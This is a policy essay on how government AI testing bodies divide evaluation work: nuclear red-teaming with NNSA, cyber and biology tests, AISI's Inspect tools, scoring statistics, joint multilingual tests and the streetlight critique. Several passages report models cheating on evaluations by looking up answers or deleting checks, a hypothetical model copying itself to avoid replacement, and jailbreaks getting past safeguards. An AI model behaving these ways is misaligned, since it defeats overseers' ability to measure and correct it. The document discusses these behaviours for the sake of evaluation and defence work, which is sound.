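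Their evidence from other industries gives more support to state involvement. They cite a comparison of nine auditing systems in which publicly accountable bodies, or private auditors appointed by those bodies, tend to do more of the auditing when the risk is high and the information is sensitive. According to the same comparison, too much public involvement can make auditing less efficient.

### Nuclear weapons

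Thurnherr and colleagues say that in some areas of national security, private developers can't work with the most sensitive material. The obvious example is nuclear design, where the examiner has to know how to build the weapon.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's warheads, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its specialists tried to make the model misbehave, to see whether someone could use it to help develop a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that they would also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that the pilot would run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found.

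The work did produce something that people without clearance could use. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish conversations about building nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories.

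NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could show the other everything. Anthropic therefore generated artificial conversations from NNSA's examples, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the agency, which checked the labels. The two sides then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of artificial prompts at more than 300.

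The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right on 96.2% of prompts overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones if the total was close to 300. With no errors in 80 tries, the true rate of false alarms could still be nearly 4%. That would mean many false alarms in real use, where almost every conversation is harmless.

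When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of real traffic, it wrongly flagged discussions of Middle East news that involved nuclear weapons. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running.

The partnership is good evidence that state knowledge can be essential, since Anthropic could not have written the list or checked the labels alone. It also shows that the state can put some of its knowledge into a form others can use. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA.

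The case offers less guidance on how AISI or CAISI should spend their time, because NNSA, the nuclear agency, did the testing. NNSA has the data, a secure place to work and specialists who can judge a model's answers. By mid-2026 it also had its own cloud system for secret nuclear data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. But it has to get its models from companies. Its head, Brandon Williams, said that industry was investing far more than government in AI and that the government could "no longer set the pace".

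### Cyber-attack

For hacking tests, the state mainly adds information about attackers. The NSA can learn from foreign communications which tools hostile governments use. The NCSC receives reports of attacks on British organisations and knows their defences. This information helps evaluators judge whether a simulated attack resembles a real one, and it makes the NCSC a useful partner in building AISI's defended ranges.

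Cyber tests measure a skill that isn't secret, and private companies such as Irregular already build hard ones. Thurnherr and colleagues say that developers can get much of the information they need for these tests without clearance, and therefore recommend grants to outsiders.

The classified cyber benchmark that Trump ordered in June 2026 seems to go against that advice. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote in Tech Policy Press that the benchmark is secret because adversaries who saw it could work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. This is a good reason to hide the questions, but it doesn't establish that anyone needed secret knowledge to write them. Any exam has to keep its questions private, and a civilian office can do that. In July 2026, for instance, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data it holds back, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST,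 NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions. The case for classification is much stronger if the NSA has put real intelligence into its benchmark, but outsiders can't tell whether it has.

Government testers also have early access to models, which is easy to confuse with having classified knowledge. In April 2026 the NSA and CAISI both had Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Anthropic could have given the same access to a university. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public institutes negotiate access for outside evaluators, which would also make those evaluators less dependent on the companies for contracts. The institutes' advantage in cyber testing would then shrink to what the intelligence agencies know.

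### Biology

Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating how much of the work on biological weapons needs clearance. Evaluators can test how well a model explains a laboratory method or finds the fault in a failed experiment, and neither ability is secret. Last year's laboratory trial with novices was a test of this kind.

One proposal would keep a narrower test inside government. Testers with nearly full access to a model's internal workings would check whether it can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. They might need classified information to recognise a correct answer, and publishing their results would be dangerous.

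Government specialists may be most useful for checking the unclassified tests. AISI says that testing directly for the ability to cause large-scale harm would be dangerous, so evaluators use safer substitutes and need domain experts to confirm that the substitutes are realistic. A good virologist can judge whether growing a harmless virus takes the same skills as growing a dangerous one. It is harder to judge whether the test covers the steps that would stop a weapons programme, and some of the people who know probably work in defence laboratories.

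That work would take a few experts part of their time, which doesn't justify classifying the field. Thurnherr and colleagues note that few people are proficient in developing biosecurity evaluations, so requiring clearances would shrink an already small pool. Chemistry can work in a similar way. CAISI helped the private company Scale AI develop DualChem, which Scale then published.

### How agencies share the work

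In the United States, the main arrangement for combining this knowledge is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024, with CAISI's predecessor as chair. The initial participants included the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Institutes of Health, the NSA, CISA and ten Energy Department laboratories.

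Members of the taskforce agreed to develop tests together and to run joint red-teaming exercises and risk assessments. Topics include hacking, CBRN weapons, conventional military capabilities and critical infrastructure. The taskforce continued after the change of president, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies, who regularly give feedback on CAISI's evaluations.

TRAINS makes the defenders' argument more precise. The energy and defence departments hold most of the secrets, while CAISI knows how to test models and deals with the companies. So a small civilian office can concentrate on weapons without holding secrets of its own, as long as the other agencies cooperate. But the state's comparative advantage doesn't automatically belong to that office. If the security agencies learned to elicit AI models' best performance, they could run the tests without CAISI. A White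 House national security memo from June 2026 may be a step in that direction. Its section on AI threats names security officials but not CAISI, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

Britain has a similar division of labour. *Letter AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025) says that AISI's scientists work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, to assess what advanced models can do in dual-use science. AISI also works with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in November 2024. The laboratory's partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast, according to Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research*. The universities' involvement suggests that much AI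 security work can involve people outside the secret services.

Countries could also divide the work among themselves. Kyle promised to share AISI's research with allies, and Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading AI companies might develop and run the most critical evaluations for everyone else. A country with no nuclear weapons and no large AI company would then do better to test for something else. Comparative advantage may therefore justify a narrow focus for the United States and a different focus for Singapore.

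### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check a secret result. Hickok points out that the June order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and offers no way to get the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Developers without clearance may not learn how their own models scored. Security staff at companies that run essential services may not see the results either, although they are among the people who most need a warning.

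Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed enormously depending on the rule for scoring cheating, and readers know this because METR published all three versions. AISI also publicly disclosed the setup error in Zero Energy. An agency that classifies a whole evaluation hides this kind of information along with the dangerous details, even though a scoring rule would rarely help anyone build a weapon.

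Some of the agencies that test models also want to use them. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) quoted the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying in August 2026 that his agency wanted "access to all the models, and we're going to take advantage of that". *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the strategy was also meant to speed up the agency's purchases of AI. An agency that breaks into foreign networks has reasons to value a model that is good at hacking, so it might prefer to keep the model's best hacking techniques to itself or go easy on a supplier it depends on. These incentives are not evidence of misconduct, but secrecy would make misconduct hard to detect.

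Commercial and political disputes add to the problem. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept working with Anthropic while the Pentagon was trying to remove the company from its military work, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. NSA staff may therefore have to judge a company that their own department is both fighting and relying on.

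Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a broader objection when AISI changed its name in February 2025. She saw the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. She argued that such models can introduce their own security flaws and that adversaries may be able to extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the idea that AISI might investigate these dangers, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would declare systems safe before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation with no ties to industry partnerships.

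Her objection partly misses AISI's stated purpose. Kyle described the Dstl work as assessing what models can do in science, not as approving them for military use, and AISI had already said it doesn't certify systems as safe. But her point about industry is harder to answer. AISI depends on companies for access to unreleased models, and Kyle said its work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with them. Moving the institute away from the defence ministry would not change that dependence.

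### What evaluators can publish

Defenders reply that an agency can keep dangerous details secret and publish much of the rest. AISI has described how it chooses tests, scores answers and moves from quick automated checks to several weeks of expert work. Other scientists can use these descriptions to criticise the method but not to confirm the score, so readers still have to trust whoever ran the test.

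Agencies can also publish what they learned from a test without publishing the test. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) reported that both companies had described security improvements they made after CAISI and AISI tested their systems. The NSA helped write the October 2026 public guidance on incidents with AI agents, and members of NIST's consortium commented on it. NNSA gave its indicator list only to a company, but the list put secret knowledge to practical use more directly than either of these publications.

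Thurnherr and colleagues propose that AI companies publish reports on their evaluations, with sensitive parts removed, and give public bodies a fuller version. Governments could do the same with their own tests. The public would get the method, the number of attempts and a rough result. Cleared members of Congress or Parliament would get everything, and independent assessors with clearance, like the research centres Liu proposed, could check it. None of these readers would need to see a weapon design to notice that an evaluator had run only three attempts or counted cheating as success.

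Someone still has to be free to publish evaluation findings, though. As a civilian agency, CAISI used to share its findings with researchers and the public, and analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. CAISI's remit is unclassified evaluation, so protecting classified knowledge can't fully explain the June order to stop publishing.

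## Do narrow evaluations improve evaluation methods in general?

The last of the defenders' four claims is that weapons and hacking tests produce methods that help evaluate other risks. If this is true, the narrow focus harms work on the neglected risks less than it seems to, because researchers who study biased answers or emotional dependence get better methods without having to develop them. Secrecy also weakens this claim, because researchers outside an agency can't use methods it keeps secret.

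The benefits come in three forms. Software is the easiest to share because anyone can download it. Methods for designing and scoring tests spread through publications. Organisations learn institutional practice by working together, for example by running the same test in several countries and tracing why the results differ.

Such benefits don't necessarily favour a narrow focus. A broad institute with the same budget might have produced them too, and the weapons testers may have borrowed some of the methods from other fields.

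### Inspect, AISI's testing software

To test a language model, an evaluator needs a program that gives the model each task, lets it use tools, runs the commands it writes without endangering other computers, scores the result and keeps a record. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free, open-source program that does all of this. The documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, lists its main components as datasets, agents, tools and scorers. Because these are separate, an evaluator can replace a set of hacking tasks with a set of medical questions and keep most of the rest.

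A companion collection, Inspect Evals, holds more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge, behaviour and other abilities. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, reports more than 240 contributors to Inspect. The institute also published the methods and some of the code for the systems around Inspect, which isolate untrusted programs, track the cost of calls to AI companies and run large open-weight models on supercomputers.

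Other evaluators do use Inspect. METR built its own testing platform on top of it. After a three-month trial of Inspect, Apollo Research gave up its in-house program because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. An AISI engineer reported that CAISI based its version of Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, on the copy in Inspect Evals. UK AISI lists Anthropic's Petri, which tests hypotheses about a model's alignment, among the outside tools that work with Inspect.

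Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also mentions two drawbacks, losing control over design decisions and the extra complexity of a program that has to suit everybody.

Almost all of these named users test for dangerous capabilities or loss of control, as AISI does. Inspect would work equally well for testing whether a chatbot gives worse advice to one ethnic group than to another, but there is little public evidence of such use. So it has clearly helped people who already worry about catastrophic risks, and has probably helped others less.

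It is also unclear how much the narrow focus had to do with it. AISI released Inspect nine months before it changed its name, when its written remit still included bias and psychological harm. But the results it published in the same month as Inspect covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, agents and safeguards, so in practice its work was already close to the narrow focus. Singapore has its own open-source toolkit, Moonshot, and has used it to test for privacy violations, fraud and other ordinary harms, so a government evidently doesn't need to concentrate on weapons to build a testing program.

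The best evidence for spillover is Inspect's sandboxing, which hacking tests made necessary. These tests have to run inside a sandbox, a sealed environment from which the model's commands can't reach anything real. AISI released its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025, other governments have adopted it, and Apollo gave secure sandboxes as one of its reasons for switching to Inspect. Anyone who tests an AI agent on fraud or on handling private data needs the same protection, though researchers who only study conversations don't.

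### Methods for getting a trustworthy score

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reflects the widest agreement on method. NAAIMES, the international network of government institutes, wrote it as guidance for outside evaluators. Much of the detail comes from NIST and AISI, including AISI's elicitation protocol and a joint paper by AISI and CAISI on analysing test records. The guidance goes beyond dangerous capabilities, and one of its examples is a company testing software that screens job applicants.

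NAAIMES asks evaluators to divide their questions into three sets before trying to draw out a model's best performance. They use two to five questions to get a feel for the model's behaviour, roughly 70–80% of the questions to try out prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. If an evaluator adjusts the prompt until the model does well on certain questions, then reports the score on those same questions, the score partly reflects the adjustments. The rule comes from machine learning, where researchers have long held back data for a final check, and it applies to any test with enough questions to divide.

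A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote and did during a test. Because models cheat, NAAIMES recommends reading transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs. When there are too many to read, another language model can scan them for signs of cheating, such as searching for the answers online or deleting a check. People then label a sample by hand to check the scanner's accuracy. AISI has released Inspect Scout, a program for this.

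Transcripts also expose errors that can make scores too low. In a 2025 international test of hacking skills, two models ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores. Narrow evaluations have contributed more to transcript checks than to the other techniques, because long hacking tasks give a model many chances to cheat and the test environment many chances to break. The checks transfer well to tests of other agents but add less to tests of a single reply, where the reply is the whole transcript.

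NAAIMES advises evaluators to run each question several times and report the uncertainty in the result. That uncertainty is easy to underestimate. Suppose a suite has 10 tasks and a model attempts each one 10 times. It always solves 5 of the tasks and never solves the other 5, so it scores 50%. If the evaluator treats the attempts as 100 independent observations, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. But the repeats add no information about how the model would do on an eleventh task, so there are only 10 observations for that purpose, and the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 16 points.

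Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the simple variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, measures how similar the outcomes of attempts at the same task are. In the example, m is 10 and ρ is 1, so the corrected variance is ten times the simple one. If ρ were 0, the simple calculation would be correct.

AISI's HiBayES software uses a hierarchical model, which groups attempts by task and estimates from the data how much tasks differ. Education researchers use similar models because pupils in the same class tend to get similar results. The method works for any subject. For example, if an evaluator asks a model one question about hiring women in 20 wordings, the 20 answers are not 20 independent pieces of evidence of discrimination, and a hierarchical model can account for this. AISI has also released optstop, which saves any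 evaluator money by ending repeated tests once the estimate is precise enough.

The fourth technique is the controlled uplift study, such as Hong and colleagues' trial with laboratory novices. Biosecurity evaluators borrowed this method from medical researchers, who were running randomised trials long before anyone tested a language model. AISI has since run a related pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit to measure how much AI raises productivity on common work tasks. NAAIMES defines uplift studies but leaves them out of its guidance, so the network's members do not yet have a shared written method for running them.

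The design transfers less easily to harm that builds up over time. To study emotional dependence, researchers would have to follow people for months, and they couldn't ethically let a participant become seriously unwell just to collect complete data. They would also have to choose what the comparison group does instead. Internet search is a natural alternative to a chatbot for someone growing cells in a laboratory, but there is no obvious equivalent for a lonely person who wants to talk.

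### Three joint tests by the international network

The international network has tested models together three times. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| Date | What the tests covered | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | School mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore |
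| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages against privacy violations, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property violations and jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards); also hacking | Singapore led the language tests |
| July 2025 | AI agents' handling of fraud and sensitive information, in nine languages; also hacking | Singapore (fraud and information), United Kingdom (hacking) |

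The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) deliberately chose an easy subject for its November 2024 test because its members wanted to find out whether three institutes would get the same result. It reported that Llama 3.1 405B scored 89.9% on school mathematics in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. After sharing their code and records, the teams traced the gap to how their programs extracted the model's answers and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

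Reading comprehension scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, though no one had made a mistake. The American team had spent longer on its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. A nine-point gap from prompting alone would be enough to reverse many rankings of rival models.

The test also revealed a risk of sharing software. The teams had used both Inspect and Moonshot and had written some of the code separately, so their errors showed up as disagreements between their results. If every institute ran the same copy of a test, an error in it would give them all the same wrong answer.

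For the language tests, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and ran them on two open-weight models. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Of the five categories tested, protection was weakest against jailbreaking. They warned that literal translation isn't enough, since an English name in a Japanese prompt can change what the prompt tests. The results came from a single run in each language, with few human markers.

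*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how questions written for chatbots were turned into tasks for the 2025 test of agents. A request that began "how can I do this" became "do this for me", and the agent got simulated tools for the task. Some of the tasks were harmless requests. In one, an agent had to post tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. An agent failed if it refused the whole task or posted the password. Kenya's team wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation.

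The agents passed only about 40% of the time in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with up to about 99% in the earlier tests of conversation. The models, tasks and numbers of prompts had all changed, so the comparison is rough. Two other language models marked the agents' work and disagreed with human markers on 23% and 28% of cases, mostly by being too lenient. This finding came from the part of the exercise on fraud and leaked information, but it is important for every kind of evaluation because many automated tests rely on such judges.

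Most of what these tests covered lies outside the narrow focus. Two of them covered hacking, and none covered chemical or biological weapons. Some lessons spread from tests of ordinary harms to tests of catastrophic risks, so the usual account, in which methods spread in the opposite direction, is at best half of what happened here. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which advises AI companies on testing for weapons and hacking in several languages, drew on the Singapore-led tests of everyday harms. Singapore AISI (2026) and its Korean counterpart followed up the 2025 exercise with one on how agents leak private data when nobody is attacking them.

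Lessons can also go out of date quickly. In the 2025 hacking tests, doubling a model's token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and it hasn't held for recent ones.

### The renaming, and what members agreed

Members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science" at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a shift towards the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator. The new name commits members to a method rather than a list of risks, which may help explain why the United States remains a member. The United States helped lead the first joint test but isn't among the participants that Vij, Seah and their colleagues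 list for the later ones.

After the meeting, members published eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, and NIST also announced them. They agreed, for instance, that evaluators should state their purpose before they begin, report uncertainty, write their main findings for non-specialists and consider different languages and cultures. These principles are modest, and none depends on the risk being evaluated. Members did not agree on whether evaluations should always rest on an explicit account of how a model's ability leads to harm. They also left open how to test a whole AI system, such as a hospital's chatbot with its instructions, data and users, rather than just the model inside it.

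In July 2026 the network met again in Seoul and completed the guidance on automated tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will work on agents next. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about methods while withholding dangerous data, which would answer part of the complaint about secrecy. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that tests of whole systems must fit the setting where people use them and reflect how people behave with them.

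The NAAIMES guidance itself warns that automating marking can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". An evaluator may end up measuring a stand-in because a computer can mark it. Better software does not prevent this and could make it worse, since more convenient automated tests make other methods look less convenient by comparison.

### Harms that a test of the model can't reach

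Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that AI testing needs to apply three lessons from medicine, aviation and car safety: measure things that matter in real use, keep revising the measurements, and build institutions that can pay for both. The team includes researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic.

Their example of misinformation shows the limits of tools for testing models. Evaluators can use software like Inspect to check a model's output for false statements, but they need experiments with people to learn whether anyone believes them. To learn whether the falsehoods spread, they have to study the websites, companies and social networks where people share them. A review that the team cites found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with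 it, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. Those figures are old now, and AISI has since run large experiments on persuasion.

Weidinger and colleagues also want testers to compare their predictions with what happens after release. In the United States, doctors and patients report suspected vaccine side effects to a national database. Regulators used these reports to discover that a COVID-19 vaccine sometimes caused heart inflammation in boys and young men, and then changed the recommended dose. Similarly, an evaluator might find that programmers misunderstand working code written by an AI, and start testing whether code is readable.

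The spillover argument faces a difficulty because catastrophes are rare. A biologist who tests whether a model helps with pathogens will almost never find out whether the score predicted anything. Someone who tests a chatbot's medical advice could compare the scores with thousands of real cases and correct the test. Because evaluation science advances by checking its predictions, it may advance faster on common harms, and the benefits would then carry over to rare ones. Cyber-attacks are a partial exception because the NCSC receives attack reports.

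Weidinger and colleagues also make a spillover argument, but they suggest beginning with the uses of AI where the risk is highest, such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with the most vulnerable people. They hope this would "lift many boats". Neither side has shown that its starting point is more useful to everybody else, and the two would probably lead to different improvements. Weapons and hacking tests have improved sandboxes, elicitation and the detection of cheating. Tests in hospitals and schools would be more likely to improve long-term studies, incident reporting and measures of what happens to users.

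### Paying for general methods directly

If the aim is better methods for everybody, a government could pay for them directly instead of waiting for them to emerge from other work. Inspect Evals is a small test case. Arcadia Impact, which maintains it, appealed to donors in the autumn of 2025 because its contract with AISI no longer covered the work. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* explains that the organisation had asked AISI for funding for three full-time-equivalent staff and got enough for 1.2, because of tax and AISI's own budget limits.

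The shortage affected the catastrophic-risk testers too. Staff at AISI and CAISI told the maintainers about tests that crashed, tests that failed unnoticed, and undetected cheating. Some users repeated one another's checks because they didn't trust the code. Researchers had written many of the tests for their own papers and had little reason to maintain them afterwards.

The AISI contract was worth £53,000 for three months. At that rate, a full year would cost about £212,000, or roughly 0.3% of the institute's annual £66 million. Donors gave the $50,000 that Arcadia wanted as a stopgap, though one of them, Marius Hobbhahn, thought a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions. The collection survived and had more than doubled in size by the following June. But a shared tool that two governments used in their testing had depended for a while on private donations, which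 suggests that narrow institutes don't automatically look after the general benefits they create. Each user gains only a little from maintenance, so none has much reason to pay for it.

Direct funding also has a weakness, because programmers who never have to run an urgent test may build features that nobody needs. An AISI engineer said that bug reports from people using Inspect Evals had helped guide the development of Inspect, and AISI wrote its playbook after two years of testing real models. Maintainers therefore need to work closely with demanding users. CAISI and AISI are such users, but a hospital regulator or an institute that studied fraud would be too.

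For software and statistics, then, narrow testing hardly conflicts with work on general methods. An institute could triple its spending on a shared collection of tests and still put nearly all of its staff on weapons and hacking. Keller, Steed and Bergman's *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* describes CAISI as working with outside researchers on open measurement questions, so even the body with the shortest list of risks counts this work as part of its job.

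Narrow evaluations are least likely to lead to long-term studies of people, because these are expensive, need psychologists and sociologists, and produce results that weapons testers have little use for. Direct funding would do the most good for these studies, but an institute with a fixed budget will have to give up some of its weapons and hacking tests to pay for them.

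## The streetlight objection as a problem of where to search

How much weapons and hacking work an institute should give up depends on what it could find elsewhere. Critics who cite the streetlight effect think it could find a great deal. The joke behind the phrase only partly fits AI evaluation.

### The lost keys and Abraham Kaplan

In the usual version, a policeman finds a drunk man crawling under a streetlight, looking for his keys. The man says he lost them in the park but is looking here because the light is better.

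*Joke* (O'Toole 2013), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the story to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924. In that version, a man is hunting in Copley Square for a $2 bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue, and he is not described as drunk. Another post in the thread quotes a 1945 joke dictionary in which the man is drunk and has lost a quarter. In a similar tale, Nasreddin, a character in Islamic folklore, searches his yard for a ring he lost in a dark room of his house. The Persian version of this tale is undated, so it is hard to tell which story came first.

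The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the joke into discussions of scientific method. In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on the behavioural sciences, he called the habit "the principle of the drunkard's search". Kaplan had come to see the philosophy he trained in as too remote from what scientists actually do, and he wanted to describe the faults of real research. Another such fault was the law of the instrument, which he illustrated with a small boy who gets a hammer and starts hitting whatever he sees. Four years later, Farris (1968), a working paper from MIT's management school, used Kaplan's phrase in its title, *The drunkard's search in behavioral science*.

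Critics of AI evaluation complain both that evaluators search in the wrong place, like Kaplan's drunk, and that they use the wrong tool, like his small boy. They tend to call both problems the streetlight effect.

The joke is also unfair to evaluators in one way, because the drunk knows where he dropped his keys. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short blog post, points out that searching under the lamp is self-deception only for someone who knows the thing is elsewhere. Someone who doesn't know should start under the lamp, provided they are prepared to search the dark alley later. Nobody knows for certain which AI risk will do the most harm, so it is useful to ask whether an institute ever moves on to risks that are harder to measure.

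### Wrong risks and convenient methods

Critics who make the wrong-risks charge say that evaluators test for hacking and weapons when the worst harm lies elsewhere. Those who make the convenient-methods charge agree with the choice of risks but say the tests are easy to run and reveal little.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that AI companies and researchers focus on the wrong risks. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences for keywords. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety, but only 10 dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health. Two of their five explanations for this gap describe a streetlight effect. Researchers study some harms because they appear in a piece of text and are easy to identify and label, and others because they allow quick progress for people who need to publish. The other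 three explanations are regulation, companies' commercial interests and industry's influence over academic research. Chalkidis and Søgaard say that their explanations rest heavily on their own perception. A keyword search will also miss papers that use other words.

The counts only partly support the charge against governments. False information and discrimination were the most popular safety topics, and malicious uses such as weapons and hacking were a distant third. A government institute that concentrates on malicious uses is therefore working on a topic that academic researchers study less than discrimination. This doesn't excuse the neglect of mental health, which hardly anyone at these conferences studies.

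The charge that evaluators favor convenient methods is the subject of *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, a talk by Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a doctoral researcher in the philosophy of AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) make the full argument in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. They agree that evaluators should study whether AI systems behave dangerously, but they object to using questionnaires, which describe a situation in a few sentences and ask a model to judge it or say what it would do. One example asks the model to imagine it is babysitting and choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal.

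Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such answers are poor evidence of how an AI agent will behave. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds it information, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its commands. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model would copy itself to avoid being replaced. In a questionnaire, the model reads that its replacement arrives tomorrow and that it can copy itself, then answers whether it will. A real agent would see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about a software upgrade and a folder of deployment files. It would have to work out what the email meant, and it would not be given a yes-or-no question.

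Several kinds of evidence suggest that the difference between a model's answers and an agent's behaviour matters. Models often change their answers when an evaluator rewords a question without changing its meaning. Models that refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry out the same requests as agents. Scaffolds also change what a model can do. In one experiment, a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, who cite this evidence, call it preliminary and say nobody has settled whether a model's answers predict an agent's behaviour.

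Their argument applies only weakly to the best tests in the narrow focus. They criticise tests of propensity (what a model tends to do) and explicitly set aside tests of capability (what it can do). In a cyber range, the model acts as an agent and either reaches the protected database or doesn't. The argument does apply to AISI's test of criminal requests, which covers a single exchange of text, and to any assessment of loss of control that relies on asking a model about its intentions. Written biology exams have a related weakness, as the laboratory trial with novices suggested.

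The two criticisms call for different remedies. An institute that relies on convenient methods needs a better test of the same risk, but one that has chosen the wrong risks needs to move staff to other risks, however good its current tests are.

### A model of how to divide the effort

Whether an institute should move staff can be put as a calculation. Suppose the value of spending x units of effort on a risk is

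V(x) = L(1 − e^(−ax))

Here L is the expected harm, meaning severity multiplied by probability, and *a* is how readily effort yields useful findings. The value is zero with no effort and rises towards L as effort grows, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. At effort x, the rate of gain is aLe^(−ax), which starts at aL and shrinks as x grows.

In a hypothetical comparison of two risks, the testable one has L = 40 and a = 0.5, so effort on it initially yields 20 per unit. The obscure one does more harm (L = 60), but the available tools are poor (a = 0.1), so effort on it initially yields only 6 per unit.

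An institute with 2 units of effort should put both into the testable risk. This yields a value of 40(1 − e^(−1)), or 25.3, compared with 60(1 − e^(−0.2)), or 10.9, for putting both into the obscure risk. Splitting the 2 units is also worse than concentrating them on the testable risk, because after 2 units, further effort there adds value at a rate of 7.4 per unit, while the first effort on the obscure risk adds only 6 per unit. The two rates become equal at about 2.4 units, and an institute with more than that should begin to divide its effort.

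With 10 units, concentration is a mistake. Spending everything on the testable risk gives 39.7 out of a possible 40, so the last few units add almost nothing. The best split is the one at which an extra unit would earn the same on either risk:

20e^(−0.5x) = 6e^(−0.1(10 − x))

The solution is x = 3.7 units on the testable risk, which leaves 6.3 for the obscure one. The total value is 61.8.

| Budget | Use of the budget | Value from testable risk | Value from obscure risk | Total |
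|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All on the obscure risk | 0 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 2 | All on the testable risk | 25.3 | 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | All on the testable risk | 39.7 | 0 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 testable, 6.3 obscure | 33.6 | 28.1 | 61.8 |
| 10 | 2 on new tests, 3.1 testable, 4.9 obscure | 31.6 | 46.1 | 77.7 |

(Rounding explains why one row appears not to add up.)

The last row shows what happens if the institute spends 2 of its 10 units on developing better tests for the obscure risk, which raises *a* from 0.1 to 0.3. It does less testing but gains about 16 points. If the research failed completely, the institute would have 8 units left to spend on its old tests, for a total of 54.8. On these figures, the research is worth funding if its chance of success is above roughly 30%.

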